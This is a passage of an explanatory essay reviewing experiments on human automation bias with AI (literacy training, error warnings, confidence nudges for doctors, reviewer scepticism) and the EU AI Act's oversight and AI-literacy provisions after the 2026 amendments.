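Few randomised studies so far have compared chatbot users with and without literacy training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that few empirical studies have evaluated automation bias at that stage of training.

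One randomised test did find a harmful effect of training. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school seniors a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, while a control group received no such text. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

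One would expect this outcome if a lesson teaches people that a chatbot makes mistakes without helping them recognise those mistakes. A short text is a weak test of literacy training, though, and a 20-hour course with practice might work better. The students also received answers to puzzles rather than documents, so this experiment, like the trials of doctors, did not test whether training helps people review a long report.

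### Reminders that the AI can be wrong

A warning is easier to give than a course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with invented tissue samples. Participants labelled each sample positive or negative according to whether it had more dark or light cells. In the first phase, a simulated AI suggested labels for 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60-to-40 split between the colours. In the second phase, participants labelled 25 samples without the AI.

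The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of giving the same information. Some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and others read neither. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning was more general: AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The table shows how often people mislabelled the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. (The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.)

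| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors in the first phase | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

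In the first experiment, only the students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who read no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error rather than accuracy, but results for the two wordings did not differ significantly. The second experiment is better evidence that a warning can help. In the third, the same warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Even with the warning, people made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI.

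Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning still protected people once the AI was off. Their evidence is that only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the gap between 15% and 24% could be due to chance.

The warnings did not clearly make people worse at labelling samples on which the AI was right. This is only slightly reassuring, because people could label most of these samples correctly without help, so ignoring the AI would have caused few extra errors. A warning is more likely to do harm when the AI's output contains correct information the person lacks, as with the manager's report on tenancy law.

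*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's written recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. As a general reminder, one group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average from three language models. The group scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

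The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The ratings are the more likely cause of the gain, because they can differ between right and wrong recommendations. The 7.6-point gain is an average over six cases, half of them with planted errors, so it might be smaller with a more accurate model.

### Reviewers who already distrust AI

Warnings are meant to make people more sceptical during a task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) looked at people who were already sceptical. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. For each of ten tables, they saw a single value and decided whether it was correct. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

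People with a less favourable view of AI caught more of the wrong values but also rejected more of the correct ones. They were more accurate overall partly because four of the seven values that counted towards the results were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 10 percentage points more of the wrong values than an enthusiast does, and 5 points more of the correct ones. With four wrong values in seven, the sceptic's accuracy is 3.6 points higher. If only 5% of the values were wrong, it would be 4.3 points lower.

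Beck and colleagues measured attitudes and did not try to change them. Sceptical participants may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables, although the result held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The study therefore doesn't show that a talk on the dangers of AI would make an employer's staff as accurate as the sceptical participants.

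The researchers did assign three other conditions at random. The first three values were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest. This made no clear difference to how they judged the other seven. Seeing an AI fail may therefore teach people little unless they know that it has failed, as Jones and colleagues also found when they withheld feedback. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect either. Shaw and Nave's bonus, which appeared to help participants reject wrong advice, was paid for each right answer and came with feedback.

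Participants in the third condition had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer values, so they accepted more wrong ones but also more correct ones, and their accuracy did not fall. This could matter for accountability at work, because an employer who asks staff to justify a decision only when they override the AI also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

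Some errors were hard to catch for reasons largely unrelated to attitude. Participants caught 82% of the values with altered digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. A reviewer who doesn't understand the rule may distrust the AI and still be unable to identify the mistake.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The supplier must design and provide the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary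 competence, training and authority.

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Separate verification is important because the two-person crews in the flight simulation worked together and were no better than individuals. However, both people still know before they start that the system has reported a match.

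Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the act lists, including recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

Article 4 is not limited to high-risk systems. From 2 February 2025, it required organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy for their work. When the European Commission put forward the amendments in November 2025, it proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and member states to encourage AI literacy. An organisation therefore needs to check the amended wording of Article 4 before relying on the 2025 text.

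If the charity were in the EU, the manager's use of a general chatbot to learn about tenancies would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect her from a wrong notice period. Article 4 as it stood in 2025 would have covered her, but a course that met its requirements might teach her about language models in general but not how to check a legal claim.

The evidence suggests that awareness is not enough to prevent over-reliance. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had worked with the AI said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had been warned. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%, yet both groups mislabelled about a third of the samples it got wrong. These people knew the system could fail, whereas Article 14 describes awareness of one's own tendency to over-rely on it. Skitka and colleagues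 taught something closer to this in their experiment with crews, but the training left omission errors unchanged.

Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision or specify how to ensure it. A certificate of attendance shows only that someone has taken a course. An employer would learn more about how well its staff review output by planting errors and omissions in a sample, then counting how many they find and how much correct output they reject.
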